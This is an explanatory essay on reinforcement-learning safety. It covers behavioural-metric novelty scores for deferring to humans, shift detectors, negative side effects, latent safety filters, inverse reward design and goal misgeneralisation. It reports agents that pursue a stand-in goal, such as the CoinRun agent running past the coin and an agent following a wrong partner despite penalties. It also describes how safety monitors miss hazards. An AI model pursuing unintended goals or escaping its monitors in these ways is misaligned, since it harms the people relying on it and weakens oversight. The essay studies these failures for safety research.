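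All the tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots that balance poles, run, hop or turn objects. In 20 tasks the agent received numerical readings of the robot's state, and the experimenters added random numbers to them. In 14 tasks it received images, with the background left clean or replaced by photographs, videos or random pixels. The background covered 93% to almost 100% of each image. Combining tasks and kinds of noise gave 370 configurations. The team trained each method 12 times on each configuration that used readings and 5 times on each that used images.

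#### The denoising factor

To look at the encoder directly, Luo and colleagues defined the denoising factor. Take an observation the agent has met. Pos is the average distance from its representation to those of observations with the same robot state but different noise. Neg is the average distance to observations drawn at random from the agent's experience. Then

denoising factor = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos)

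If Neg is 1.0 and Pos is 0.2, the factor is 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.67. A perfect encoder has a Pos of 0 and a factor of 1. The factor is 0 if the encoder responds as strongly to a new background as to a random change of scene, and negative if it responds more strongly to the background. For each observation, the team sampled 16 others of each kind.

The factor depends on the agent as well as the encoder, because each agent visits different states. An agent that keeps returning to similar positions under varying noise can get a misleadingly good value. For a fairer comparison, the team added an isolated test, in which a SAC agent collected the experience for every method and a separate encoder learned from it using only the metric's training target.

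#### Results

Deep Bisimulation for Control consistently did worst of the seven methods. SAC and DeepMDP, which use no metric, did well on both readings and images. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (Tomar, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) had already reported that a simple baseline with reward prediction and self-prediction beat Deep Bisimulation for Control on six tasks with distractions.

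Two metric methods scored highest, SimSR on most tasks with readings and RAP on most tasks with images, but neither result is strong evidence for the metric. RAP used a setting from its published code that, according to Luo and colleagues, "almost disables metric learning". SimSR's distances cannot exceed 2, so it can't reproduce a behavioural metric with larger values. It also includes self-prediction and rescales every representation to the same length.

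In further experiments on six of the tasks with readings, the team traced SimSR's success to those two additions. Its performance fell sharply without self-prediction. The team then added a similar rescaling, called layer normalisation, to other methods. The table shows the average reward per episode, out of a possible 1,000, under the strongest noise, before and after this change.

| Task | SAC | DeepMDP | Deep Bisimulation for Control | SimSR |
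|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot running | 635 → 535 | 348 → 776 | 24 → 343 | 761 → 762 |
| Four-legged robot running | 234 → 484 | 381 → 891 | 220 → 291 | 847 → 833 |
| Finger turning an object (hard version) | 178 → 496 | 168 → 926 | 98 → 96 | 885 → 917 |

With normalisation, DeepMDP, which doesn't use a metric, matched SimSR. In the image-based tasks, the encoders already had layer normalisation, and removing it made every method much worse.

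The most direct evidence comes from the isolated test, where encoders trained only on a metric filtered out some noise but had lower denoising factors than encoders trained only on self-prediction. Adding a metric to self-prediction generally brought no further improvement. Normalisation raised the denoising factor substantially for self-prediction but only modestly for the metrics. MICo's factor stayed low, as expected for a distance that isn't zero even between a state and itself.

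In a plain-language summary of the work, Luo and colleagues suggest why self-prediction might filter out noise. When the representation is much smaller than the observation, the encoder has to drop something, and it keeps what helps to predict rewards and next representations. Self-prediction itself doesn't force any two representations together, and even an encoder that kept the whole image could satisfy it. No theorem guarantees that the encoder will drop exactly the distractors, or that it will drop the vase.

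These isolated results come from six tasks with noisy readings, so they don't prove that a behavioural metric never helps, and a better way of learning one might still help. For now, an engineer who wants an encoder that ignores distractors has more reason to use self-prediction and normalisation than a behavioural metric.

#### Backgrounds the agent had never seen

In 56 of the configurations, the background at test time was new to the agent. The video backgrounds came from clips of cars driving. Each agent trained on four or five of these clips, and the test clips came from a separate set.

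Most earlier papers had used greyscale videos, which were not much harder than a clean background. Even SAC lost little reward when switched to unseen greyscale clips. Earlier metric methods may therefore have done well in this setting because the test was easy. Unseen colour videos were clearly harder.

Every method struggled when the agent trained in front of one still photograph and then met another. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the lack of variety in training, since with a video background, the agent at least sees that the background can change while the task stays the same. By the same reasoning, a new poster is more likely to disturb the corridor robot's encoder if a single poster hung there throughout training.

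### From average distances to alarms

A high denoising factor sounds like a promise of few false alarms, but the two can come apart.

In 314 of the 370 configurations, the test noise was of the same kind as the training noise. In such conditions, a percentile threshold fixes the request rate no matter how well the encoder filters out the background. The 56 configurations with unseen backgrounds are the relevant ones, because only new distractors can push the false-alarm rate far above the level the engineer chose.

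Even there, the factor is an average, while alarms come from the states with the highest scores. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and every state's nearest neighbour in the store is the same state with an old background. One encoder moves each representation by 0.2 when the background changes, so the robot never asks for help. Another moves nine representations in ten by 0.1 and the tenth by 1.1. The average shift is 0.2 for both, so with a Neg of 1.0 both have a denoising factor of 0.67, but the second encoder triggers a false alarm in one state out of ten.

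The threshold also matters. The denoising factor compares the effect of a background with the distance between random states, whereas the deference rule compares it with distances to nearest neighbours, which are much smaller. In a store with many thousands of states, almost any ordinary state has a close neighbour, so the threshold might be 0.1 instead of 0.5. If a new background moves every representation 0.2 away from everything in the store, the robot asks for help at every step, even though its encoder still has a denoising factor of 0.67.

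An alarm also counts as false only if the agent would have acted well without help. SAC lost little reward with unseen greyscale videos in the background, so most requests for help caused by those videos would have been false alarms. When agents failed in front of an unfamiliar photograph, a request would often have been justified, because the picture, though harmless, had disrupted the policy. Counting false alarms therefore requires knowing, for each state, whether the score exceeded the threshold and how well the agent would have done without help.

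No published study appears to have made this count for a behavioural score. Luo and colleagues measure reward and average distances, but their agents don't ask for help. Trinh and colleagues count requests, but the agent whose request rate they controlled asks when it is unsure of its next action, not when a behavioural distance is large. It would not be difficult to train a policy, build a generic and a behavioural score for it, set both thresholds at the same percentile, change the background, and count the requests in episodes the policy would have completed safely by itself. Until someone does this, the claim that behavioural scores cut false alarms rests on the collapse proof, which applies to the exact metric, and on indirect evidence about encoders.

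### Behavioural metrics as exploration bonuses

Some researchers already use behavioural metrics to measure novelty for exploration bonuses, which are extra rewards for reaching states unlike those the agent has visited. A high novelty score then attracts the agent, whereas under a deference rule it makes the agent stop. Luo and colleagues cite two examples that use learned metrics to shape the reward: *Efficient Potential-Based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Using Inverse Dynamic Bisimulation Metric* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) and *Rethinking Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Effective Metric-Based Exploration Bonus* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024).

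If the novelty bonus depends on pixels, a screen showing random noise always looks new, and the agent may stay in front of it instead of exploring. An exact behavioural metric gives no bonus for the screen, but before the agent has found any reward, when exploration matters most, it gives no bonus for anything else either. The 2023 method adds a term for differences in the action that seems to have led from one observation to the next. This term can distinguish states before any reward arrives because it depends on what the agent can do rather than on reward.

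Success in exploration would be weak evidence about how often a novelty score raises false alarms. An agent that follows a misleading bonus wastes some steps in a simulator but can still learn a good policy, so a high final reward does not show how many such errors occurred. In a deference rule, the same error sends an unnecessary request to a person.

### Alarms that wait for performance to drop

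Another way to avoid alarms about posters is to measure how well the robot is doing instead of how unfamiliar a state is. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) built a detector that reacts only when new surroundings make the robot perform worse on average than in training.

The method starts with a trained policy and an upper bound on its average loss in environments like those it trained in. The designers define a loss between 0 and 1 for each episode and derive the bound from a result in statistical learning theory. For a robot arm that learned to pick up mugs, the loss was 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failure. The bound was 0.1, with at most a 1% chance of being wrong.

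After deployment, the robot records its average cost over n new episodes. This average could be high by chance, so the detector subtracts an allowance of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted risk of being misled by chance. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds the bound. With δ = 0.04 and ten attempts, the allowance is about 0.40, so an alarm requires an average cost above 0.50, or at least six failed grasps out of ten. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%, the sum of the two risks.

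This guarantee is stronger than any that the novelty scores in the previous sections can provide, because it also holds in new surroundings. If the robot performs as well as before, the alarm stays silent with a probability of at least 95%, however much the walls have changed. Farid and colleagues compared their detector with two standard ones on a simulated drone that had to avoid obstacles. One standard detector used the policy's confidence in its chosen manoeuvre, and the other used the policy's highest raw output. All three detectors responded about equally well to changes that made flying harder, but the two standard ones also raised alarms for changes that did not affect the drone's performance.

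The drawback is that the detector relies on the robot's failures to identify a problem. When the experimenters replaced the mugs with bowls, it raised the alarm after four attempts in simulation and three with a real arm. That delay may be acceptable when the robot only drops a few bowls. When errors are irreversible, an alarm after the third one is too late, and the agent needs a warning based on its state before it acts.

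The detector also depends on the cost function its designers chose. That function can include anything the robot's sensors can measure, and a penalty for broken objects would make the alarm respond to breakage. If the function covers only late or missing parcels, the corridor robot can break a vase on every trip without setting off the alarm.

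## Side effects the training reward does not count

If the robot breaks a vase on its way to a delivery, that is a negative side effect. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) define this as an undesired effect that an agent's actions have in addition to the intended ones. A self-driving car that speeds through puddles and splashes pedestrians causes one, even if its driving minimises travel time. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida also caused one when it ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it carried on cleaning.

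Designers can penalise any side effect they think of, but Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot can do damage in too many ways to list, from shorting out an electrical socket to scraping the walls. A feature is an unpriced hazard if changing it would do harm but the designers have not included a penalty for that change in the training reward.

### A box pushed into a corner

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test for side effects. An agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid. It loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. A box stands in the way, and moving into it pushes it one cell in the same direction unless something blocks it. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a longer route, it pushes the box to the right, where it could still push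 it back.

The reward does not depend on where the box ends up. A second score, hidden from the agent, subtracts 10 points if the box is in a corner and 5 if it is against a continuous wall. Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms for a million steps each. Both learned to collect a high reward but ignored whether they could move the box back. Leike and colleagues don't consider this a fault in the algorithms, which could not learn about the hidden penalty.

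### The argument and its premises

The argument that a behavioural score misses side effects has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The harm lies in a feature on which the training reward does not depend.
2. That feature does not affect anything that later changes the reward.
3. A behavioural metric gives distance zero to states that differ only in such a feature.
4. Therefore a behavioural score cannot rise because the agent meets the hazard, or because it has done the harm.

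The conclusion does not rule out that the score rises at the right moment for another reason. A building site contains both unfamiliar obstacles that slow the robot down and unfamiliar things it could break, so an alarm triggered by the obstacles might protect the breakable things by chance.

The first premise is true of most side effects, but not all. In Boston, self-driving cars programmed to avoid obstacles stopped for seagulls that stood in the street and refused to move. Saisubramanian and colleagues count this as a side effect, yet a reward for short journeys would already count the delay. They also note that companies usually test for catastrophic failures before release, so the worst foreseeable harms are likely to carry a penalty. The remaining harms are those nobody foresaw, as when a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor for dust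 and sucked it in.

#### Harms that also obstruct the task

The second premise is the weakest, because many harms interfere with the agent's task. A vacuum cleaner with hair caught in it stops collecting dirt, so a behavioural metric distinguishes it from one that is running normally. Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by whether they prevent the agent from finishing its task. They consider the ones that prevent it relatively easy to identify, but add that side effects often don't affect the task, and that designers have trouble anticipating the ones that don't.

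Even the box in the gridworld doesn't quite satisfy the premise, because a box that cannot slide any further blocks the agent like a wall. Suppose the agent is beside the corner and moves towards it. The agent stays where it is if the box is in the corner, but otherwise it enters the corner and ends up further from the goal. The bisimulation metric therefore gives the states with and without the box in the corner a distance above zero, although a policy-dependent metric gives zero if the agent's usual route never touches the box again.

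Even when the distance is above zero, it doesn't measure the harm. It depends on how the box limits the agent's movements on the way to the goal, not on whether anyone can undo the push. A box in the middle of the agent's route may produce a larger distance than one stuck in a corner, even though the agent could easily put the first box back.

A side effect can also change the reward too little for the novelty score to flag it. Suppose the corridor robot is two steps from the goal, with a vase in the next cell, and broken glass traps its wheels for one step one time in 20. In that cell, the distance between the trapped state and the free state is 1.9. The distance between the state with a vase ahead and the same state without one is then 0.9 × 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.09, and it shrinks by a tenth with each extra step between the robot and the vase. An exact metric could still detect this difference,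 but a learned encoder places even ordinary states slightly apart from each other, so 0.09 could easily fall below the threshold.

#### Metrics that drop the reward

The collapse proof establishes the third premise for the exact bisimulation metric, but the premise can fail for policy-dependent metrics and for learned encoders. Some recent methods called bisimulation don't use the reward. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) trained a bisimulation encoder on top of pretrained image features so that a planner would ignore new backgrounds and moving distractors. It removed the reward gap from the formula and kept only the difference in where actions lead.

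Without the reward gap, the metric merges all states, as it does when every reward is the same. Toso and colleagues avoid this collapse with an extra training term that forces the representations to vary. The information their encoder retains therefore depends on that term and on the task of predicting the next representation. The encoder made planning more robust in a maze and in a pushing task, but we can infer little from this about how a reward-based metric would treat a vase.

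The argument is therefore conclusive for an exact bisimulation score applied to harms that do not affect the task. A learned score may detect some of these harms, but its training does not ensure that it will.

### What the robot met in training

Whether a generic score does any better depends on the robot's history. The table compares three histories, assuming the vase never affects the reward.

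| In training | Now | Generic score | Exact behavioural score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vases | A vase in the shortcut | Can rise, if the encoder represents the vase | 0 |
| Vases on shelves | A vase in the shortcut | Can rise, if the encoder represents where the vase is | 0 |
| A vase in the shortcut, broken in every episode | A vase in the shortcut | Stays low | 0 |

#### An object never seen before

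A generic score is most likely to help when an object is entirely new. Amodei and colleagues argue for caution about unplanned changes because people have often arranged their surroundings the way they like them, so a disruption is more likely to be bad than good. This argument supports asking about an unfamiliar object in the robot's path, but it doesn't help the score distinguish a vase from a poster.

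#### A familiar object in a dangerous place

If vases stood on shelves throughout training, the robot's store contains many images that include vases. An encoder that records which objects are present, but not exactly where they are, would make a vase on the floor look familiar.

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested whether an encoder keeps information about an object's position. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze that contains one block. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same planned push was safe in one scene and led to a collision in the other.

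The encoder received camera images that showed the block. It had learned by predicting its own next representation and the agent's actions, with no information about safety. The typical distance between its representations of the two scenes in a pair was about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between scenes from different pairs. A safety classifier using these representations gave both scenes the same label in all 600 pairs.

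The block had also changed position during training, so this experiment does not test a novelty score directly. The encoder was neither a general-purpose pretrained one nor one trained on a behavioural metric. But the result is a warning about both kinds of score, because it shows that a learned encoder can lose even features that matter to the task. The block physically stops the ball, so an exact behavioural metric for reaching a goal would have kept it.

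#### A harm that was routine

If the robot broke a vase in every training episode, both scores stay low because broken vases are familiar to it. The same would happen in the gridworld, because an agent that has learned the short route pushes the box into the corner every time, so its store contains many states with the box there.

*Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) gives a more everyday example of a robot that pushes a box over a rug and dirties it because its model does not include the rug. In a building with rugs on most floors, the robot would do this constantly. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that an agent may observe a scratch it has made on a wall without recognising it as undesirable. No threshold on a novelty score would reliably catch routine harms, because the score measures how unusual a state is.

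Engineers could try to make every harm unusual by training only on harmless episodes, but someone would first have to identify and remove the harmful ones, which requires information that the reward left out. In one of the robot experiments described below, a filter trained this way prevented only about a third of the failures.

### Latent safety filters

The closest evidence from robots comes from latent safety filters, which check each action a robot is about to take and replace it if it looks dangerous. These filters work on the latent representations of a world model. The model has an encoder and a network that predicts the next representation from the current one and an action, so the robot can use it to predict an action's consequences before taking it.

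People first label recorded observations as safe or failed, and a classifier learns to give each representation z a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative for failures. The filter then learns a value

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next representation after action a. The value is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If the margin is 0.6 now and must dip to 0.2 on even the safest course, the value is 0.2. A negative value means that the robot can no longer avoid failure. When a proposed action leads to a value below a small threshold, the filter switches to a fallback policy. A deference rule would hand the decision to a person at the same point.

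These filters start with information that a novelty score lacks, because people have already identified the vase as a hazard and labelled it. They are relevant to the argument because of how they handle failures missing from the training data.

#### Treating uncertainty as danger

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) added a novelty score to a latent safety filter. They trained several networks to predict the next representation. The networks should agree in situations the training data covered well, so their disagreement serves as the score. The researchers set the threshold using held-out familiar trajectories, much as in the usual deference rule. The filter treats any imagined step above the threshold as a failure and steers the robot away from it in advance.

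In a simulated driving task, the training data consisted of 1,000 safe trajectories that never entered the dangerous region. With a disagreement score, the filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. With a score that measured only how common a representation was, it identified just 56% of the unsafe states. World models tend to predict familiar scenes when they go outside their training data. In one example, the model predicted that a car entering an unknown danger zone would reappear somewhere safe. A score based only on the predicted scene misses this error because the scene is familiar, whereas the disagreement score also takes into account the action that led there.

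In a second simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The table shows the results for 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Time the filter was in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Labelled failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Novelty only, trained on successful episodes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
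| Labelled failures and novelty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The filter trained only on successful episodes treated every failure as new, and cut failures from 41% to 28%. Combining labels and novelty worked better than using either alone, but the filter intervened much more often. A version with a cruder measure of uncertainty cut failures to 18% but left 28% of episodes unfinished.

Seo and colleagues also tested their filter on a real robot arm pulling blocks from a Jenga tower. When they replayed 50 recorded attempts that had ended in a collapse, the filter prevented more collapses than one without the novelty score. They assume that no visual distractions appear while the robot is working, so their results don't show whether the filter would also stop the robot when a new poster appears.

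#### When the predictions agree and are wrong

Networks trained on the same data can make the same wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) placed a slippery patch in a simulated driving task, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, describe a related problem in a widely used type of world model. They started imagined sequences from unfamiliar states in four simulated control tasks. The sequences tended to drift towards familiar states, and disagreement fell as they did, even though the imagined robot was no longer where a real one would have been. When the familiar states were also highly rewarded, the model predicted too much reward.

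Cao and Bansal's filter instead measures the world model's recent errors. At each step, it compares the predicted representation with the one the encoder produces from the next camera image. The filter then uses the lowest safety value it finds within a radius of the next prediction. Larger recent errors widen that radius, which makes the filter more cautious.

The filter adjusts the radius as the robot moves. In the simulated arm experiment, the radius starts at the 80th percentile of past errors. If the next error falls outside the radius, the filter moves to the 84th percentile; if it falls inside, to the 79th. A fixed cap limits the radius. In the slippery patch, the errors rose at once, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle.

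In the arm experiment, a robot arm had to carry a globe to a shelf without knocking over a vase. In one example, a filter without adjustment reacted only after the vase had tipped too far to recover, while the adaptive filter pulled the arm back in time. Cao and Bansal then disturbed the world model by delaying its images or changing its time step. Under these conditions, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures but often stalled. The adaptive filter completed the most tasks, with far fewer failures than the other two filters.

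They also ran 480 trials with a real robot arm that threw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images were delayed, the adaptive filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other filters.

This is good evidence that prediction errors can reveal a faulty world model, but weaker evidence about side effects. The training data for the vase experiment included 1,286 labelled failures. If nobody had labelled a toppled vase as a failure, nothing in the training data would have lowered the safety value near it. Prediction error would also have missed this kind of routine harm if the vase had toppled exactly as the model predicted, because there would have been no error to detect.

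### Hazards missing from the representation

Both filters compute their warnings from the representation, which limits what the warnings can reveal. Mootz and colleagues state as a proposition that if an encoder gives two states the same representation, any rule that depends only on the representation and the action must make the same decision in both. Disagreement between prediction networks depends only on those two inputs, so if the representation omits the vase, the networks disagree by the same amount whether or not the vase is there.

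Observing the robot for longer helps only if the missing feature eventually affects something the representation keeps. The ball stops when it hits the block, so its position no longer matches the prediction, but this error appears only after the collision. A vase that affects nothing else never causes an error. If the representation contains only the part of the state that evolves independently of the vase, and the robot chooses its actions from that representation, then every sequence of representations has the same probability with or without the vase. No calculation based on those sequences can detect the vase.

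#### Missing information that looks like chance

An outcome can look random when a feature that affects it is missing from the observations. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The two look the same on camera until rice falls out. Half the training trajectories used an empty bottle. With enough such data, several prediction networks should make the same forecast, for example that a tilt causes a spill half the time.

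Seo and colleagues' score would then be zero. The score is the uncertainty of the networks' pooled forecast minus the average uncertainty of their individual forecasts, and the two are equal when all the forecasts are the same, however uncertain each one is. The subtraction keeps the filter from reacting to ordinary randomness, but here the apparent randomness is the only sign that something is missing.

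The camera-only world model in the experiment was also overconfident. For more than half of the movements that caused a spill, it put the probability of a spill below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake only once. Kim and colleagues then adjusted each controller's threshold so that both spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle. The camera-only controller had to be more cautious to reach that rate, so it raised many false alarms and allowed only 18% of the harmless movements with an empty bottle, compared with 60% for the controller with touch.

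In another experiment, the robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with an infrared camera, but failed in 17 with only a colour camera. The colour-only filter intervened at widely varying temperatures, and its fallback policy had not learned that lifting the pan would help. A human could have chosen the right action, but the requests for help would have been just as unreliably timed.

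The infrared camera helped even when the robot had it only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct infrared images from colour ones, and with that model's filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The timing remained erratic because the colour image did not show how hot the wax was.

#### Misses hidden in an average

A filter can meet its overall safety target and still miss a hazard that its representation omits. Mootz and colleagues set each filter's threshold so that it should accept about 2% of dangerous actions. The filter whose representation had lost the block accepted 1.8% of all dangerous actions, but 15% of those that were dangerous because of the block. The overall rate stayed low because it mostly reflected collisions with the walls, which depend on the ball's own movement.

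Mootz and colleagues also trained a second encoder on the same images, using only labels for whether an action had led to a collision. Its filter distinguished the two scenes in 86% of the pairs and accepted only 3% of the dangerous actions involving the block. It also rejected 16% of safe actions instead of 30%, and the planner reached 72% of its goals instead of 39%. Adding the labels to the world model's own training helped much less, distinguishing the scenes in only 10% of the pairs. A second encoder can recover information the first one discarded if the camera recorded it and somebody has labelled the harm.

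## Wrong objectives in situations that look familiar

When the corridor robot breaks a vase, it still takes the parcel to the right place. An agent can also pursue the wrong objective, and the more capable it is, the more harm it can do. One possible cause is a misspecified reward, which doesn't match what the designer wants. Another is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is right but the agent learns to pursue something else that always accompanied the reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) distinguishes the two by whether the agent received correct feedback during training.

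Suppose the parcel is for a person who always sat at a desk at the end of the corridor during training but has since moved. If the designer rewarded the robot for reaching the desk, the reward was misspecified. If the designer rewarded it only for handing over the parcel, but it learned to go to the desk, its goal has misgeneralised. Either way, the robot goes to an empty desk, and the corridor looks much as it did during training.

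A misspecified reward distorts even an exact behavioural metric, because the metric uses the wrong rewards to calculate distances. In goal misgeneralisation, the rewards are correct, and the problem is mostly in what the agent and its encoder learned from them.

### The stated reward as evidence

A behavioural metric applies the stated reward literally in every state, including states the designer never thought about. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer chose it with certain surroundings in mind, so it is good evidence only in those surroundings. If two rewards would have produced the same behaviour in training, the robot should seriously consider that the designer may have meant either one.

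To make this precise, they describe an episode by a list of feature counts φ, such as the number of steps and the number of grass cells crossed. A reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and the episode's total reward is the weighted sum w·φ. The designer writes down weights w̃. Let φ̃ be the average feature counts of a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour there:

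P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃)

Here w stands for the true weights, and β expresses how reliable the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability the robot gave to w beforehand. Z(w) adds up exp(β · w·φ) over all the rewards the designer could have written, using the feature counts each would produce. Z(w) keeps the formula from favouring weights that give every behaviour a high score.

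#### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a grid they call Lavaland. A robot must reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. The training map contains dirt and grass but no lava, and the designer forgets that lava might exist.

The lava count is therefore 0 in φ̃, as it would have been under any other reward the designer could have written. The formula multiplies the lava weight by zero everywhere, so the stated reward provides no evidence about that weight. The robot learns the designer's preferences about grass but stays as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

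Suppose the stated reward gives 20 for reaching the target, and subtracts 1 for each step and another 2 for each grass cell. On a new map, the direct route takes six steps, two of them across lava, while a detour over dirt takes nine. The robot assigns equal probability to extra lava weights of −10, 0 and +10. To keep the example simple, assume it is certain of the other weights.

| How the robot evaluates a route | Direct route | Detour | Choice |
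|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reward, taken literally | 20 − 6 = 14 | 20 − 9 = 11 | Direct |
| Average over the possible lava weights | 14 | 11 | Direct |
| Worst of the possible lava weights | 14 − 20 = −6 | 11 | Detour |

Uncertainty protects the robot only if the robot also plans cautiously, because averaging over the uncertainty gives the same choice as ignoring it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of possible weights and evaluate each step by the worst of them.

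Such a planner needs a reference point because adding a constant to a feature can change which option has the best worst case. If every candidate reward assigns zero to the starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is, which is close to deference. The planner worked best when the researchers used the average feature counts from training as the reference point.

In the experiments, lava covered 5% of the test map. The robot largely avoided it, even when it had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings per cell, which the designer's reward combined in a weighted sum. But a cautious planner avoids everything unfamiliar, including what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They expect that the robot will eventually have to ask the designer about what it is uncertain of. In the example, the direct route could be worth anything from −6 to 34, which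 would be a wide enough range to justify asking.

#### If lava and dirt look the same

Suppose the robot plans with an encoder that gives lava and dirt the same representation. An encoder that reproduced the bisimulation metric for the stated reward would do this, because stepping onto either one reduces the reward by 1 and the robot in this grid can keep driving afterwards. If lava destroyed the robot, the encoder would represent the two differently, because the robot would lose the target reward.

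The merged representation has no separate lava count, so the robot has no lava weight to be uncertain about. The direct route has the same features as six steps over dirt. It is worth 14 under every candidate reward, so its worst case is also 14 and the robot crosses the lava. More cautious planning would not help. The robot also would not ask the designer, because all its candidate rewards agree.

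The closest test of this in *Inverse Reward Design* used a classifier that labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target before the reward was applied. Lava had to get one of these three labels, and there was a fair chance that at least one lava cell would be classified as a target. Every method, including the cautious planner, did worse than with the raw readings. But the planner's inference could still use the raw readings, so it kept information that a complete merger would have removed.

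Another version of Lavaland shows how an encoder could lose a different kind of warning. The robot has two terrain sensors whose readings always match in training. On the test map, one sensor registers lava as grass and the other registers it as the target. The stated reward doesn't specify which sensor the designer meant the robot to rely on, so the cautious planner goes to a target that both sensors register as a target. An encoder could hide the disagreement if it had compressed the two readings into one because the second added nothing in training.

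Engineers face a related problem when they learn the reward from human examples instead of writing it. *GIFT* (2026), which concerns robots in changed surroundings, warns that a learned reward may assign arbitrary or misleading values to states outside the training data. A behavioural metric based on such a reward might, by chance, place lava far from dirt or right next to it.

#### When no single reward is right

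*Inverse Reward Design* assumes that one true reward applies both in training and afterwards. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, argue that such a reward may not exist. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has mixed up which switch is which, so any reward that looks right to the supervisor sends the robot to the unsafe state.

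They propose inferring which states the person expected the robot to visit or avoid. Their method finds the plans that would best achieve the stated reward if the environment were as the person pictures it. A state that none of these plans visits might be forbidden, and one that all of them visit might be required. The robot goes ahead if it can respect all these expectations in the real environment. Otherwise, it asks about the specific states that prevent this.

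In five kinds of small gridworld, the method used between about 1 and 14 questions per problem on average, and it is guaranteed never to choose a plan that violates an expectation. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated expectations in almost every case, but it didn't calculate probabilities over rewards, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original.

The robot bases its questions on what the person expected, not on how unusual a state is, so it can ask about states that look entirely familiar. But the method needs a model of the person's beliefs and a way to tell the states apart. If an encoder has merged a forbidden state with a permitted one, the robot can't ask about the forbidden one alone.

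### When the agent learns a stand-in

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of an agent learning the wrong goal from the right reward. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10, for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

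Under Langosco and colleagues' definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment and its behaviour is better explained by the pursuit of some reward than by a fixed mechanism without a goal. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little further training. Otherwise, they call the problem a failure of capability.

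Their main example is an agent that must visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. In training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. The agent's observations included its own past reward, so it had evidence of the mistake throughout.

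The line between goal misgeneralisation and capability failure can be hard to draw. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a gridworld agent that trained with the goal always in the top right corner and got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, although Shah and colleagues would probably call it a capability failure. The agent's policy was a small decision tree, and people could see in advance from reading it that the agent hadn't learned the general goal. Reading the policy can therefore reveal the problem without a novelty score, at least when the policy is simple enough to read.

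#### Rare examples in training

Varied training helps. The CoinRun agents did much better when the coin's position was random in just 2% of training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) considers levels that distinguish the true goal from the stand-in, because pursuing one doesn't achieve the other. It describes the risk as greatest when such levels are almost absent from training but make up nearly everything the agent meets later.

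A few distinguishing examples may not be enough, however. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese and varied the cheese's position within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept relying on the location instead of the cheese until the region was quite large.

Rare examples are a problem for generic scores too. A nearest-neighbour score rates a new state as familiar if its store contains even one similar state, but the agent may need many examples to learn the right goal. When there are some examples but not enough, the agent still pursues the stand-in goal and the score no longer flags the state.

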